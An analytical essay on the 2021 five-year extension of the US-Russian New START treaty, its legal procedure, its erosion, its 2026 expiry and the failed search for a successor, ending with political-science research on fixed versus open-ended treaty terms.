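The legal text, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2021), is very short. The American embassy sent a note proposing to extend the treaty by five years, to 5 February 2026, citing paragraph 2 of Article XIV. If Russia accepted, the note and the Russian reply would together form an agreement to extend. The Russian ministry quoted the proposal in full and accepted it.

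That first exchange created the agreement but did not bring it into force. Each government still had to confirm in a further note that it had completed its internal procedures, and the agreement would take effect on the date of the later note. The governments exchanged these notes on 3 February.

The two governments agreed on nothing else in the notes, which did not mention the warhead freeze of the previous October, new verification measures or future talks. The Russian Foreign Ministry, quoted in Interfax's *New START extended for 5 yrs on Feb 3* (2021), said that the treaty would remain in effect "exactly as it had been signed, without any amendments or additions". The extension therefore kept the central limits, the inspection rules, the right to withdraw on three months' notice and Article XIV's provision that a later agreement could supersede the treaty at any time.

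The diplomats also left out a safeguard that Russian specialists had recommended. The 2020 legal study in Russia in Global Affairs examined what would happen if a new American president took up the extension only after 20 January. It concluded that the only way to save the treaty would be a clause applying the extension provisionally from the day the parties agreed to it, while the Russian parliament considered the bill. Russian law allows this if the government submits the agreement to parliament within six months.

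Without such a clause, the extension depended on the Russian parliament finishing by 5 February. The quickest ratification the study had found was that of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which took 28 days. At that pace the Russian law would have been ready on 23 February, 18 days after New START had expired. The two governments must have been confident that parliament would act within days.

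### Why Russia passed a law and the United States did not

Biden needed no new Senate approval, because the treaty the Senate approved in 2010 already contained the extension clause, as WAMC's *In Phone Call, Biden Presses Putin Over Cyber Breach, Navalny* (2021) explained. The American "internal procedures" therefore involved no vote, and senators had no chance to delay the extension or attach conditions.

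Russia's rules come from the Russian Federation's *О международных договорах Российской Федерации* (1995), the federal law on international treaties. They work in four steps:

1. Article 1 applies the law to every international agreement whatever its form, including an exchange of notes.
2. Article 15 requires ratification for any agreement on disarmament or arms control.
3. Under Article 14, Russia ratifies by passing a federal law.
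4. Under Article 17, the Duma votes on that law, the Federation Council must consider it, and the president then signs it.

The Russia in Global Affairs study found a second reason why the extension needed ratification. New START gives foreign inspectors diplomatic immunity and exempts their personal belongings from customs duty. These are exceptions to ordinary Russian law, so extending them also required parliament's consent.

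The Russian president could not extend the treaty alone, because parliament had not given him that power in 2011. Arms Control Wonk's *Russian New START Resolution*, which reprints an American translation of the bill at its second reading, lists the powers he did receive. He could decide on new types of strategic weapons, set the direction of further talks and negotiate with other leaders.

This arrangement suited the extension because only the Russian parliament had to vote, and Putin could count on a unanimous result there. Most Republican lawmakers in Washington criticised the decision, so a two-thirds majority in the Senate would have been doubtful, and even a successful vote would have taken far more than two weeks.

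### The contrast with 2010 and 2011

New START had taken about ten months to go from signature to entry into force. The dates below come from the State Department, the Congressional Research Service, the Russia in Global Affairs study and The Moscow Times' *State Duma Ratifies New START* (2011).

| Step | The treaty, 2010–2011 | The extension, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments agree | 8 April 2010 | 26 January |
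| American approval | More than 20 hearings; Senate vote of 71–26 on 22 December 2010 | President's decision |
| Bill goes to the Duma | 28 May 2010 | 26 January |
| Duma's final vote | 350–96, one abstention, on 25 January 2011 | 399–0 on 27 January |
| Russian president signs | 28 January 2011 | 29 January |
| Entry into force | 5 February 2011 | 3 February |
| Days from agreement to entry into force | 303 | 8 |

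Much of the delay in 2010 came from each legislature watching the other. The Duma's international affairs committee recommended approval on 8 July, then stopped work to stay in step with the Senate. Russian deputies had reason for caution, because the Senate had failed to approve the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. In September the Senate Foreign Relations Committee attached interpretations on missile defence and other matters to its resolution of approval, and in November the Duma committee reopened the Russian bill to add conditions. After the Senate voted on 22 December, the Duma needed only about a month for its three readings.

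Only Russia's legislature voted on the extension in 2021, so the Duma did not have to wait for or respond to an American resolution. The Duma's rules also let deputies pass a ratification law at the first reading and skip the other two, which suits a short, unamended bill.

### Why it went so quickly

By January 2021 the extension clause had been in force, unchanged, for nearly ten years, and Russia had been offering an unconditional extension since December 2019. A quick extension had been possible since then, but it required an American government willing to accept it. Biden announced his decision the day after he took office. Because the clause and the Russian offer were already in place, the extension took only two weeks.

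Article XIV of New START removed the need for a Senate vote on an extension and set its maximum length. This made extension much easier, but only for governments content with the existing terms. START I also had an extension clause, and a new American president took office more than ten months before the treaty expired, but neither government wanted to keep it as it stood.

Putin had already publicly offered to extend New START, and his Foreign Ministry had put the offer in a diplomatic note, so Russia had nothing left to decide in January. OSW gives two reasons why he wanted the extension so much. Russian leaders feared an arms race against a richer opponent, which they associate with the Soviet defeat in the Cold War, and the treaty confirmed Russia as the legal equal of the United States. Ryabkov said the extension would give Russia "predictability of US programmes in the strategic sphere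 in the medium term".

This commitment also explains the pace in parliament. Russian officials had spoken of weeks or months, and the Russia in Global Affairs study had estimated that the whole process would take at least 45 days. The bill passed both houses and reached Putin's desk in three days. Baklitskiy notes that the Russian parliament had last shown such speed and unity over the annexation of Crimea in 2014. The earlier warnings had some basis, because the Russian nuclear agreements in the study had taken about seven months to ratify on average. But the warnings described the ordinary timetable, and they also put pressure on Washington to decide early.

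The extension left the treaty's terms unchanged, so the two governments had no definitions or numbers to negotiate. The October proposals had failed over what counts as a warhead and how to verify a freeze, and neither government raised those questions in January. The Russian Embassy in the USA's *President of Russia Vladimir Putin signed the Federal Law* (2021) states that the extension required no extra money from the federal budget, which removed another possible reason for delay.

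The deadline had some effect. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov complained in opening remarks at a briefing (Ryabkov, 2021) that the Trump administration's reluctance to hurry had created a time pressure that was "completely unnecessary". Baklitskiy thinks that the shortage of time led Washington to accept Moscow's proposal of five years without conditions. This is a convincing explanation for the lack of conditions, since nobody could have negotiated new verification rules in two weeks. It is a less convincing explanation for the length, because a one-year extension on unchanged terms would have needed the same notes and the same Russian law, and Putin had said in December that he would accept one. Biden's team chose five years because it preferred that length.

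As the expiry date approached, new American demands became impractical, and the only extension still available was the one Russia had proposed. The date therefore helped Russia more than the United States, the reverse of what Billingslea had expected.

### The case against five unconditional years

Billingslea had stated his objection before Biden took office. In remarks published on 8 December, he said that a simple extension that did not use Putin's acceptance of a warhead limit "would demonstrate a profound lack of negotiating acumen". In January he said that a five-year extension "really abandons all the leverage one has with the Russians".

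Most Republican lawmakers made the same case, arguing that the treaty was badly flawed and that a shorter extension would have given Washington more leverage in later talks. Reif and Bugos quote Senator James Risch, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, as saying that Putin now had "no incentive to negotiate" and would decline further talks. Representative Mike Turner supported an extension but thought five years too long while Russia was building new kinds of weapons outside the treaty. Senator Tom Cotton accused Biden and the Democrats of returning to "their old, weak, dovish ways", according to the Arms Control Association. But Senator Todd Young, also a Republican, welcomed the decision in a joint statement with the Democrat Chris Van Hollen, with whom he had introduced a bill in 2019 calling for an extension.

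The administration made three points in reply:

- Psaki said that the extension "makes even more sense when the relationship with Russia is adversarial", as a government has more need of verified limits on a rival than on a friend.
- The Pentagon's press secretary, John Kirby, in *Statement by John Kirby, Pentagon Press Secretary, on New START*, said that the United States could not afford to lose the treaty's inspections and notifications, and that an extension to 2026 allowed "time and space" to explore new agreements.
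- Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that an unconstrained nuclear competition "would endanger us all". RFE/RL's *U.S., Russia Extend New START Nuclear Arms Treaty For 5 Years* also reports his promise to hold Russia to account for its other conduct while the two countries worked together on arms control.

Kirby's argument was weaker on inspections than it sounded, because the pandemic had stopped them in March 2020 and the extension did not restart them. With the extension, the United States was certain to keep the ceiling, the data exchanges, the notifications and a legal right to inspect once conditions allowed. Ryabkov said on 11 February that the two governments had begun working to restart inspections.

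The claim about leverage holds only if Washington could credibly threaten to let the treaty expire. Billingslea had made that threat for months and obtained an offer of a one-year freeze without verification. The Biden administration was less likely to succeed with it, because its officials were saying publicly that the country needed the treaty. Compared with Russia's October offer, Biden gave up an unverifiable one-year freeze on all warheads and gained four more years of limits with agreed verification. Most governments would take that exchange, though Billingslea would answer that the freeze could have been a starting point for something better.

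Risch's point about incentives is harder to dismiss. With an expiry date in 2022, both governments would have had to talk within the year, while nothing in the notes required them to use the five years for anything. Biden kept two ways of changing course, because a new agreement could have superseded New START at any time and either party could still have withdrawn. But a government must justify withdrawal by extraordinary events, so it is a poor way to push along a slow negotiation. A short extension would have created more pressure, but each further extension would have required another Russian law, and there was some doubt about whether Article XIV allowed a second extension at all.

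On 27 January Ryabkov told reporters that the extension was "on our terms: for five years without preconditions, without any additions", Daily Sabah reported. Two weeks later he said that it was "not based on any concession by either side". The first description is accurate if the outcome is measured against the American demands of 2020, but the second is closer to the truth if it is measured against the treaty both countries had ratified, since Washington agreed only to continue it.

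### What the extension left open

The Congressional Research Service confirms that the administration extended the treaty without a freeze, so there were still no limits on short-range warheads or warheads in storage. According to PBS's *Russian lawmakers approve New START nuclear treaty extension* (2021), Ryabkov confirmed to Russian lawmakers that the Avangard glide vehicle would count under the treaty. But the two governments had not agreed what to do about the new long-range weapons that the treaty did not cover.

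China remained outside the treaty, so the extension did not bind it. Its Foreign Ministry welcomed the extension on 27 January. The Biden administration dropped the idea of three-way talks and planned to approach China separately.

On 11 February Ryabkov set out Russia's own list. He said that a future "security equation" must include missile defences and conventional precision weapons capable of strategic tasks. He also wanted common rules for outer space, and wanted talks to give priority to the medium-range missiles that the INF treaty had banned until 2019. Russia did not insist on a single treaty and would accept a package of linked agreements, some with a different legal status.

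The two governments were further apart on warheads than they had appeared in October. Blinken wanted arms control that covered all of Russia's nuclear weapons. Ryabkov proposed concentrating, "as before", on deployed warheads, because they were the most immediate threat. He also said verification must match the subject and scale of each agreement and could not be "universal or limitless".

The notes set no date for new talks. On the day the extension took effect, Baklitskiy argued that the real deadline was earlier than February 2026, because Donald Trump or someone with a similar approach might win the 2024 election. That left just under four years. New American administrations also usually take several years to fill their senior posts and finish reviewing nuclear policy, and he thought the two countries could not wait that long. He recommended starting consultations at once, even if they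 were little more than an exchange of information.

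## The extended term, the 2026 expiry and the search for a substitute

After the extension, the two governments did not start talks until June 2021, when Biden and Putin met in Geneva and launched a Strategic Stability Dialogue, a series of meetings between officials to "lay the groundwork for future arms control and risk reduction measures". The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) describes two agendas that barely overlapped. Washington wanted a future agreement to cover every Russian nuclear weapon, while Moscow also wanted to discuss missile defence, outer space and non-nuclear weapons. Blinken and Ryabkov had stated much the same aims in February. The dialogue ended after about eight months, following Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, when the extended treaty still had four years to run.

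### How the treaty stopped working before it ended

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2022 the United States proposed restarting them and Russia refused, according to CISAC's *Responding to Putin’s Proposal to Extend New START*. The State Department's count of inspections since 2011 therefore stayed at 328 for almost six years, until the treaty expired.

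The notifications lasted longer. The State Department counted about 25,400 by the start of February 2023, roughly 4,100 more than in mid-December 2020. That is about 160 a month, compared with about 180 a month over the treaty's first ten years. So after nearly a year of war in Ukraine, each side was still telling the other about its missiles and bombers at close to the usual rate.

The violations the State Department found in January 2023 concerned inspections and the joint commission, not the number of Russian weapons. On 21 February Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, citing British and French nuclear weapons and what he called Western efforts to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, he would resume only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine, and he wanted France and Britain included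 in any further arms control talks. An American president could not have met either condition by changing how the United States carried out New START.

The data exchanges stopped within weeks. In late March, Isachenkov (2023) reported in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* that a senior Russian diplomat had said Moscow had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests. Russia had promised in February to keep observing the separate 1988 agreement on missile launches. In June the United States suspended its part in the verification system. Both governments said they would stay within the central limits.

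| Period | Central limits | Inspections | Data exchanges and notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 to February 2023 | Legally binding on both | None | Both sides took part |
| February 2023 to February 2026 | Binding in the American view; Russia promised to observe them | None | Russia stopped in early 2023, and the United States followed |
| Since 5 February 2026 | Russia observes them as long as the United States does | None | None |

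Each side could still watch the other from space. CISAC thought satellites could check the limits of 700 and 800 with fairly high confidence, because those limits apply to missiles, launchers and bombers, which are large. The limit of 1,550 warheads is harder to check because a missile with one warhead looks much like a missile with several.

The American reports on Russian compliance reflect that difficulty. After the suspension, the State Department assessed that Russia "did not engage in any large-scale activity above the Treaty limits". In its report on 2024, issued in January 2025, the department judged that Russia was "probably close" to 1,550 deployed warheads for much of the year and "may have exceeded" the limit by a small number at times. The Federation of American Scientists notes that this assessment relied on American intelligence collection rather than on inspections. A few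 extra warheads would make no military difference, but the United States could no longer establish whether Russia was complying, which the treaty's inspectors had helped it do.

### Planning for the end, 2023 to 2025

Nobody negotiated a successor in the three years after the suspension. In 2023 Ryabkov told TASS that Russia would not discuss arms control under "so-called compartmentalization", by which he meant separating nuclear weapons from the rest of Russia's relationship with the United States. That separation had made most of the agreements possible during the Cold War and for some time after it. American and Chinese officials held talks on nuclear weapons in November 2023, but China suspended them the following year over American arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions.

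Meanwhile, American officials and members of Congress were preparing for a time without limits. Members of the House Armed Services Committee called Biden's extension "naive" in 2023. Late that year, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*, a bipartisan congressional commission on strategic posture recommended planning to put more warheads on land-based missiles, restore some B-52 bombers' nuclear role and reopen missile tubes on submarines. In June 2024 Pranay Vaddi, the senior arms control official on Biden's National Security Council, said that the country might need more deployed warheads "in the coming years". Biden's 2024 nuclear employment strategy did not order an increase, leaving the decision to his successor.

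The main reason for this was China, which had more than 600 warheads by 2025. The Pentagon had put the figure in the low 200s in 2020, and in 2024 it expected more than 1,000 by 2030. Billingslea had wanted China included before its arsenal grew, and he was right that it would grow. But New START's expiry did not bring China closer to accepting limits in the months that followed.

### Putin's offer of one more year

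On 22 September 2025, Putin told Russia's Security Council that the country was "prepared to continue observing" the treaty's central limits for one year after its expiry on 5 February 2026 if the United States "acts in a similar spirit". After that year, he said, Russia would decide whether to keep up "these voluntary self-limitations". Similar promises had kept the SALT limits in place, and the one-year period matched Putin's October 2020 proposal.

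Three features of the offer affected what happened next. It covered only the numerical limits, without inspections, data exchanges or notifications. Putin also made it conditional on the United States taking no steps that upset the balance of deterrence, such as deploying missile-defence interceptors in space, which the Trump administration was planning. Finally, Liang (2025) pointed out in *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension* that Putin did not say Russia needed an American agreement or even an announcement. It would be enough for the United States to stay under the limits.

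The first American reactions were friendly. Trump's press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called the proposal "pretty good", and on 5 October Trump told a reporter that it "sounds like a good idea to me". In July he had called the loss of nuclear restrictions "a big problem for the world". But his administration never sent a formal reply.

Trump could probably have accepted the offer in a speech. The Senate's 2010 resolution on New START required any further arms reduction agreement to go through the treaty process, but according to the Congressional Research Service, a non-binding political commitment may not need Senate action.

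The arguments against accepting came mainly from people who doubted Russia or worried about China. In *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?*, Weaver (2026) counted at least nine arms control agreements that Russia had violated under Putin. Charles Richard, a former commander of US Strategic Command, told senators that a one-year extension would constrain the United States more than Russia, prevent an American response to China and increase uncertainty because it had no verification (Washington Examiner's *Farewell to arms control*). In *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon arms control official, thought Trump's eventual refusal was right.

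Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American delegation that negotiated New START, argued the other side before the Senate Armed Services Committee. She said the United States should not have to deal with China's build-up "while simultaneously facing a rapid Russian upload campaign". Uploading means putting stored warheads on missiles that already have room for them, and she thought Russia had the capacity and experience to do it faster than the United States. A CISAC analysis from autumn 2025 concluded that a one-year extension was "worth a try", because the nuclear balance would not shift much by early 2027 and the United States could still upload afterwards.

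Richard is right about verification, but that is not a reason to refuse, because the United States would have no inspections either way. His point about China depends on how much the United States could have added in one year. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that loading more warheads onto the submarine force would take many months, because each boat has to return to port in turn, and that the work on submarine tubes and empty silos could take years. The United States could have done the planning and much of the preparation during the year while staying under 1,550, so it would have given up little by making the promise.

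### 5 February 2026

In an interview that The New York Times published on 8 January, Trump said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires. We'll just do a better agreement." He added that "a couple of other players" should probably join. He said he thought Chinese participation was appropriate but that he "would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese". Kimball (2026), in *Trump on New START*, contrasted the remark about expiry with what Trump had said the previous July, and noted that the administration had set out no strategy for negotiating with Russia or for bringing in China.

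On 4 February the Russian Foreign Ministry confirmed that it had received no formal answer to Putin's offer. New START expired the next day. Trump then answered on social media that "rather than extend" the treaty, American experts should work on "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty that can last long into the future". The parties had already used the treaty's only extension in 2021, so nobody was proposing to extend it. In practice Trump was turning down Putin's offer of a one-year promise.

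On 6 February, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, explained the administration's position to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the main multilateral forum for such negotiations. He said Russia's larger number of short-range weapons was an "intolerable disadvantage" to the United States and criticised New START for leaving them out. He wanted future talks to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and China's growing stockpile. China's ambassador for disarmament, Shen Jian, replied that his country would not take part "at this stage" and urged Washington to respond positively to the Russian offer.

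DiNanno's speech repeated most of the American position of early 2020, but in 2020 the two countries could still use the treaty's extension clause.

### Was there a six-month understanding?

On the day the treaty expired, Axios reported that American and Russian representatives had discussed an informal understanding in talks in Abu Dhabi. Both sides would observe the limits for six months while they began negotiating a new agreement. Some observers took this as more or less settled. Two days later, in their podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) talked about a "handshake deal", but stressed that it had no verification or agreed definitions, so each side could in practice do what it liked.

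There is good evidence that the two sides discussed the idea, because Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed it, but only weak evidence that they adopted it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Axios itself reported that neither president had approved the arrangement. American officials did not confirm even the discussions, and Trump published his refusal the same day. Foreign Minister Lavrov told the Russian parliament on 11 February that a Russian "moratorium" would last "only as long as the United States does not exceed the above limits", and that he had "reasons to believe" Washington was in no hurry to abandon them. He would probably have cited an agreement if there had been one. Liang also reported that DiNanno had described stored American warheads as capacity that the president could order into use.

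Any six-month period would have ended around 5 August. On that date the newspaper Kommersant cited a source as saying that there was no dialogue with Washington and that Russia saw no point in offering new initiatives. Whatever the negotiators in Abu Dhabi intended, the talks that the six months were meant to allow did not take place.

### Forces since the expiry

Neither government has announced that it has gone above the old limits. Public information isn't enough to tell whether either has, because they stopped exchanging data in 2023 and neither has to publish anything. Most of what is public concerns American options.

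The US Air Force said after the expiry that it was ready to add warheads to its land-based missiles and restore nuclear capability to all its B-52s if the president ordered it. Its spokesperson would not comment on the posture of the forces, and the government had announced no specific plans to enlarge the arsenal at that point (TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*). The Federation of American Scientists estimated how much each part of the force could grow:

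- **Land-based missiles.** All 400 carry one warhead each. About half could carry three, which would add up to 400 warheads.
- **Submarines.** Full loads would add 800 to 900 warheads, but planners want to keep some missiles lightly loaded so that they can attack a single target. An increase of 400 to 500 is more realistic.
- **Bombers.** Up to 800 weapons are available, hundreds of them already stored at the bomber bases. Crews could load these within days or weeks, at the price of a greater risk from accidents and terrorism.
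- **Russia.** Its land-based missiles could take about 400 more warheads and its submarines 200 to 300, with hundreds more for its bombers.

The Federation thinks it highly unlikely that both sides would load everything, but if they did, their deployed arsenals could nearly double. Writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which supports arms control, Knox (2026) said in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* that hundreds of weapons could go into service within weeks and that the deployed arsenals could double within a few years.

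To comply with New START, the Navy disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 submarines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. A law of July 2025 provided $62 million to begin reversing this after 1 March 2026, less than a month after the treaty's expiry. Restoring all the tubes would add 56 launchers. The twelve submarines normally in service could then carry roughly 190 to 240 more warheads, at the current four or five per missile. The Federation expected internal opposition and thought the work would take several months, if not years.

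For Russia, Lavrov's conditional promise remains the main public commitment. A practical weakness is that Moscow has to judge American compliance from outside. Lewis, speculating about the future rather than reporting an increase, pointed out that submarines could leave port with more warheads than before and the Russians would not know. Under New START, a Russian inspector could have checked.

### Ten months without negotiations

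Both governments said during 2026 that they wanted talks, but they meant different things. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new era of arms control that included China, and State Department officials proposed multilateral talks on strategic stability. In June Ryabkov said Moscow saw signals that Washington might discuss some aspects of the subject, possibly bilaterally. According to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, he also said that no dialogue existed at the time and that a full one would require changes in American policy towards Russia.

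On 28 September Peskov said that talks on a replacement for New START should have begun "yesterday" because such a complex matter needs "very lengthy, meticulous, and expert-level negotiations" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). This sounded like an invitation, but three weeks later Ryabkov said that Moscow did not yet see the preconditions for resuming a bilateral dialogue on strategic stability, according to the newspaper Vedomosti. Russia may have wanted credit for being willing to talk while it held out for concessions on Ukraine and other matters. It may also have been in no great hurry.

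In November the leaders of the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a military alliance led by Russia, regretted that nobody had taken up the Russian proposal to preserve the limits (Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026)). The one year that Putin had offered still had almost three months left.

Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin held their first three-way summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nuclear weapons were on the agenda, apparently because Trump insisted. In the fourth and last point of their joint declaration, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) contains nothing else on the subject and does not mention New START, numerical limits or negotiations.

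The declaration gave no time frame for the dialogue, which also had no venue or agenda (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026). Putin acknowledged afterwards that the document set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said the three countries would continue to coordinate at working level, the closest thing to a next step that anyone announced.

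The following day, Ryabkov said the summit might bring a detailed discussion of nuclear arms control closer, but that there were no grounds to expect "a formalised dialogue", whether with the United States alone or with China as well (Kommersant, 20 November).

Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, called the declaration useful but "woefully insufficient". In the Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he wrote that the same three countries, with Britain and France, had made a stronger statement in January 2022, in which they also said they wanted progress on disarmament. The five have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, but it has produced no tangible arms control. He proposed that they freeze their forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers, and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles while the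 United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. As of December 2026, there were no such negotiations in any format.

China has agreed to discuss nuclear risks with the United States and Russia, whereas in 2020 it offered such a discussion only among all five permanent members of the Security Council. The agreement doesn't commit China to any limit on its forces, and Chinese officials still say that the United States and Russia must first reduce their larger arsenals.

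### Five years of restraint, or a renegotiation that never came

Supporters of the extension can argue that it produced five years of restraint. Russia and the United States were on opposite sides of a major war for four of those years, and by the American account neither went far above 1,550 warheads, if at all. Both had enough warheads in storage to go much higher. The Federation of American Scientists reports that both militaries planned their modernisation on the assumption that the other would stay at New START levels, and that Russia is thought to have taken warheads off several types of missile to comply.

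Some of this restraint might have happened anyway. In 2020 the Pentagon had no plans to change its forces if the treaty ended, and the programmes to replace American missiles and submarines were running late. Neither government has announced an increase since February 2026, which also suggests that neither was eager to exceed the limits. This evidence is limited, because ten months is a short time to reload a submarine fleet, and a government that had begun would have no reason to say so.

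The better evidence that the limits mattered is in American legislation. Congress authorized the Air Force to restore the nuclear role of 30 B-52s once New START expired, and tied the submarine money to a date just after the expiry. Legislators would not have needed those dates if the treaty had not been constraining deployments. But the amounts are modest, and Congress took neither step until about the last fifteen months of the treaty. It is difficult to name a weapon that the extension kept either side from deploying in its first three years.

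The information the treaty provided may have been worth more than its ceiling on strategic weapons. For two years after the extension, including the first year of the war in Ukraine, the United States kept receiving regular data on Russian strategic forces and several notifications a day about their movements and status. A one-year extension would have guaranteed these only until February 2022, the month of the invasion. Their value is hard to measure, but American officials trying to judge Russian nuclear threats in 2022 presumably preferred to have the notifications.

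The extension did not limit weapons that New START left out. China's arsenal grew to about three times the Pentagon's 2020 estimate. Putin announced in 2023 that Russia had put short-range nuclear weapons in Belarus. Russia also kept working on a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone that no treaty covered.

Critics say the extension postponed renegotiation, and the record of the talks supports them. Senator Risch had said in 2021 that Putin would have no incentive to negotiate, and eight months of dialogue did not even produce a shared agenda. The notes extending the treaty did not require more. Baklitskiy was also right to warn that the real deadline was the 2024 American election.

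But the criticism assumes that a shorter extension would have led to a negotiation, which the dates make doubtful. A one-year extension would have ended on 5 February 2022, nineteen days before Russia invaded Ukraine. The governments would have had to agree on another extension, and Russia's parliament would have had to ratify it, while Russian troops gathered on the border. A two-year extension would have ended on 5 February 2023, sixteen days before Putin announced the suspension. The prospect of losing the treaty might have made both sides negotiate seriously in 2021. More probably, they would have extended again at the last minute or lost the limits several years earlier, because their disagreement over missile defence and short-range weapons was too large to settle in twelve months.

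The governments eventually did face a deadline, which gives a direct test of whether one would have helped. From 2021 everybody knew that New START would end on 5 February 2026 and that its extension clause was used up. As the date approached, Putin made an offer that would have postponed the question for a year, and the Trump administration neither accepted it nor proposed a text of its own. The deadline did not produce an agreement because neither government feared it enough. Trump expected to get a better agreement later, and Russia would not discuss a successor while its dispute with Washington over Ukraine continued.

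The critics have a stronger case about the first year. The two presidents took more than four months after the extension to set up their dialogue, which then dealt with the largest and most difficult questions. A treaty covering all warheads was out of reach, but restarting the existing inspections may not have been. Both governments said in February 2021 that they were working on it, and the obstacles then were mostly rules on testing, quarantine and travel. If inspections had resumed before February 2022, Russia might still have ended them a year later. But the United States would have had recent counts of Russian warheads to start from when it tried to work out, in 2024, whether Russia was over the limit.

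## What research and other treaties show about fixed and open-ended terms

New START is one case, so its last year cannot show whether an end date generally helps or hurts cooperation. Political scientists have started by asking why governments choose end dates at all. Much of this work is by Barbara Koremenos of the University of Michigan, who built a mathematical model of the choice and then tested similar predictions on a random sample of international agreements.

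### Learning how a treaty works

Koremenos published the model in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), and Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations* (2007) reprints a shortened version. In the model, governments learn what a treaty is worth to each of them only by living under it. When they sign, they may know roughly how much they will gain together but not how the gains will be split. An end date lets them correct the split once they have seen it.

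In the model, two governments sign a treaty that lasts for two periods and produces a known total gain, g. The first government expects to receive m and the second expects the rest, g − m. They actually receive m + e and g − m − e, where e is a random error set once, when the treaty begins. Each government's fortunes also change every period for unrelated reasons, such as a good harvest. Koremenos calls these changes noise and writes them as u. The first government therefore gains m + e + u in the first period, and it sees only that sum.

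The two governments can sign one treaty for both periods, or sign one for the first period and then renegotiate it. Renegotiating has drawbacks, but it lets them estimate e from their experience and adjust the terms to restore the split they originally expected. Either government can also break the treaty, though it harms itself by doing so.

The assumptions explain why anyone would want an end date:

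- Governments are risk-averse, meaning that they dislike uncertain results even when the average is the same. If they weren't, they would sign permanent treaties and save the cost of renegotiating.
- A treaty that covered every possible future would be too expensive to write. If it weren't, nobody would need to renegotiate.
- Renegotiation is costly. If it were free, governments would renegotiate whenever they learned something, and all treaties would be short.
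- Breaking a treaty is costly. If it were free, governments would sign permanent treaties and break them when they wanted new terms.
- Governments care about the future, start with the same beliefs and revise them by the rules of probability.

Koremenos predicts that the less certain governments are about the split, the more they will favour a fixed term with renegotiation. More noise should make them favour it less, because they will have learned less by the time they renegotiate.

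Her numerical example shows how noise makes it hard for a government to tell whether a treaty is favourable. The error e and the noise u can each be −2, 0 or +2, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Without noise, a government that was 2 units better off than it expected would know that the treaty was the reason. With noise, a favourable treaty in an ordinary year and an ordinary treaty in a lucky year are equally likely explanations, each with a probability of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

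When Koremenos raised the chance of an error in the split from 60 percent to 100 percent, the better choice switched from one long treaty to two short ones. When she held that chance at 60 percent and raised the chance of noise from zero to 40 percent, the better choice switched from two short treaties to one long one. With more than two periods, the governments choose a limited first term followed by a permanent treaty. More noise makes the best first term longer because the governments need more time to learn.

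This version of the model suits a treaty whose effects are uncertain at first and then become clear. Koremenos notes that other subjects face repeated shocks, and that governments may then prefer a series of fixed-term agreements. If there are many parties, renegotiation may be too difficult, and they may instead give an institution the power to adjust the terms, as they did with the International Monetary Fund. Caps on strategic weapons look more like the subjects that face repeated shocks. China's growing arsenal, American missile defences and the war in Ukraine disrupted New START, and the parties did not learn about any of these by watching the treaty work.

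The model also makes renegotiation look safer than it is. Koremenos fixes the bargaining result in advance, so governments with something to gain reach a deal, and assumes their relative bargaining power stays the same. She acknowledges that renegotiation would correct less, and so be worth less, if the government that did well under the treaty could use its gains to bargain harder. She also notes that a party may leave when a term ends, as the United States did with the International Coffee Agreement.

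### What governments choose in practice

*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005), a statistical study, found that governments used fixed terms more often when uncertainty was greater and they were more averse to risk, and less often when a fixed term was more burdensome. The results held in a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security.

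In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2009) describes drawing a random sample of agreements on the four subjects from the more than 50,000 agreements that governments had by then registered with the United Nations. She left out agreements with only one state as a party, those too vague to judge performance, and those that only implemented another agreement. One team judged what problem each agreement was meant to solve, and a separate team recorded its clauses, with at least two people coding each agreement. The separation matters because a coder who knew an agreement had an end date might be tempted to call its subject uncertain.

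At that stage the sample had 145 agreements, of which 25 concerned security, a category that included disarmament. The coders found serious uncertainty about future conditions in 68 percent of the security agreements, compared with 80 percent of economic, 48 percent of environmental and 43 percent of human rights agreements. Koremenos counted an extended agreement once but a renegotiated one as new. Under those rules, SORT and New START would be two agreements, and the 2021 extension would not be counted separately.

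*Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) uses an expanded sample of 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004, more than half of which had fixed terms. The United Nations handbook states that most treaties last indefinitely, but it is about treaties with many parties, while Koremenos's sample also includes two-party agreements on matters such as investment and food aid, many of which governments expect to replace.

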